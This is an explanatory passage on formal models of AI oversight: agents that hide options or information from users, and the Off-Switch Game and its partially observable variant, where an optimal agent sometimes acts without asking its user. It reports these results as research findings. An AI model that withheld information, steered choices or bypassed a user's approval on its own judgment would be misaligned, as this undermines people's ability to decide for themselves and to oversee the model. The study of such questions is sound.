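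- **Simplifying a choice.** One of two command options is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better option, while the full manual also gives its value. If the user makes mistakes according to the same kind of formula as Lang and colleagues' judge, with β = 1, the summary earns an average of 3.93 and the manual 3.86. The manual does worse because the user is more careless when only 1 is at stake.

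The first of these is hard to distinguish from deception, although the agent acts for the user's benefit. Emmons and colleagues show that the agent doesn't need it when communication is free in both directions. They generally avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's strategy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. Knowing the agent's strategy would also have corrected the judge in the logging example, and it is just as hard to achieve in practice.

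They also simulated a game in which a person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. The person sees the first number for every product, while the agent sees the second for some of them and can hide products from view. When the agent had no private information, hiding products always lowered the payoff. The more the agent knew, the more products it was best to hide, though hiding too many destroyed useful information. When the person chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for them. These results come from one artificial game with simulated people.

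### The off switch when the human knows less

An agent that can be stopped can also choose whether to let its overseer decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human either approve the action or switch it off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting immediately earns an average of 1 and switching off earns 0. Waiting earns an average of 2, because the human approves the action only if it is worth 4. A robot that aims to maximise value to the human therefore has no reason to avoid the off switch, provided the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows.

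Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption about knowledge. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff to both of them if the code is run. If it isn't, they both get 0.

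| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user then refuses modern code on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best they can do without communicating, so the optimal agent sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational user whose aims it shares.

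If the agent could tell the user the code type and always waited, the user could make the right decision in all four cases, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the agent can communicate everything it observes, or the human already knows everything relevant that the agent knows, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the agent always waits.

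Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In a second version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best by always waiting. The user then approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the user sees the full number and the agent still always waits, the user also approves on version 1.1, and the average rises to 7/6. But the agent can do better by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B, which the user refuses only on version 1.0. This raises the average to 4/3. Giving the user more information therefore makes both better off, but the agent defers less.

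This happens because the user also learns something from the agent's decision to wait. If the agent waits only with code B, the user can tell from its waiting that the code is B, and a user with the full version number can make better use of that knowledge. Garber and colleagues give similar examples in which an agent defers less after losing information or after gaining a limited ability to send messages. In one family of examples, the agent goes from always waiting to almost never waiting after gaining a single possible message. Better information still affects deference when the user ignores what the agent's decision to wait reveals, so these signals don't fully explain the effect.

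The results for complete information and complete communication are general theorems about this model. The surprising results are also proven, but they show only that certain outcomes can occur, which a single constructed example is enough to prove. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in real use. Their model has one round, identical payoffs, a rational human and no penalty for asking, whereas a real agent may act many times for a busy user.

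Acting without asking is optimal in these games only because the payoff includes everything that matters to the user. Garber and colleagues point out that a real payoff function may leave out some of the user's preferences. In the File Deletion Game, the agent's acting independently raises the payoff by an average of 0.75, and legacy code comes up half the time. Always waiting therefore becomes the better policy if the user values being asked before the agent runs legacy code at more than 1.5.
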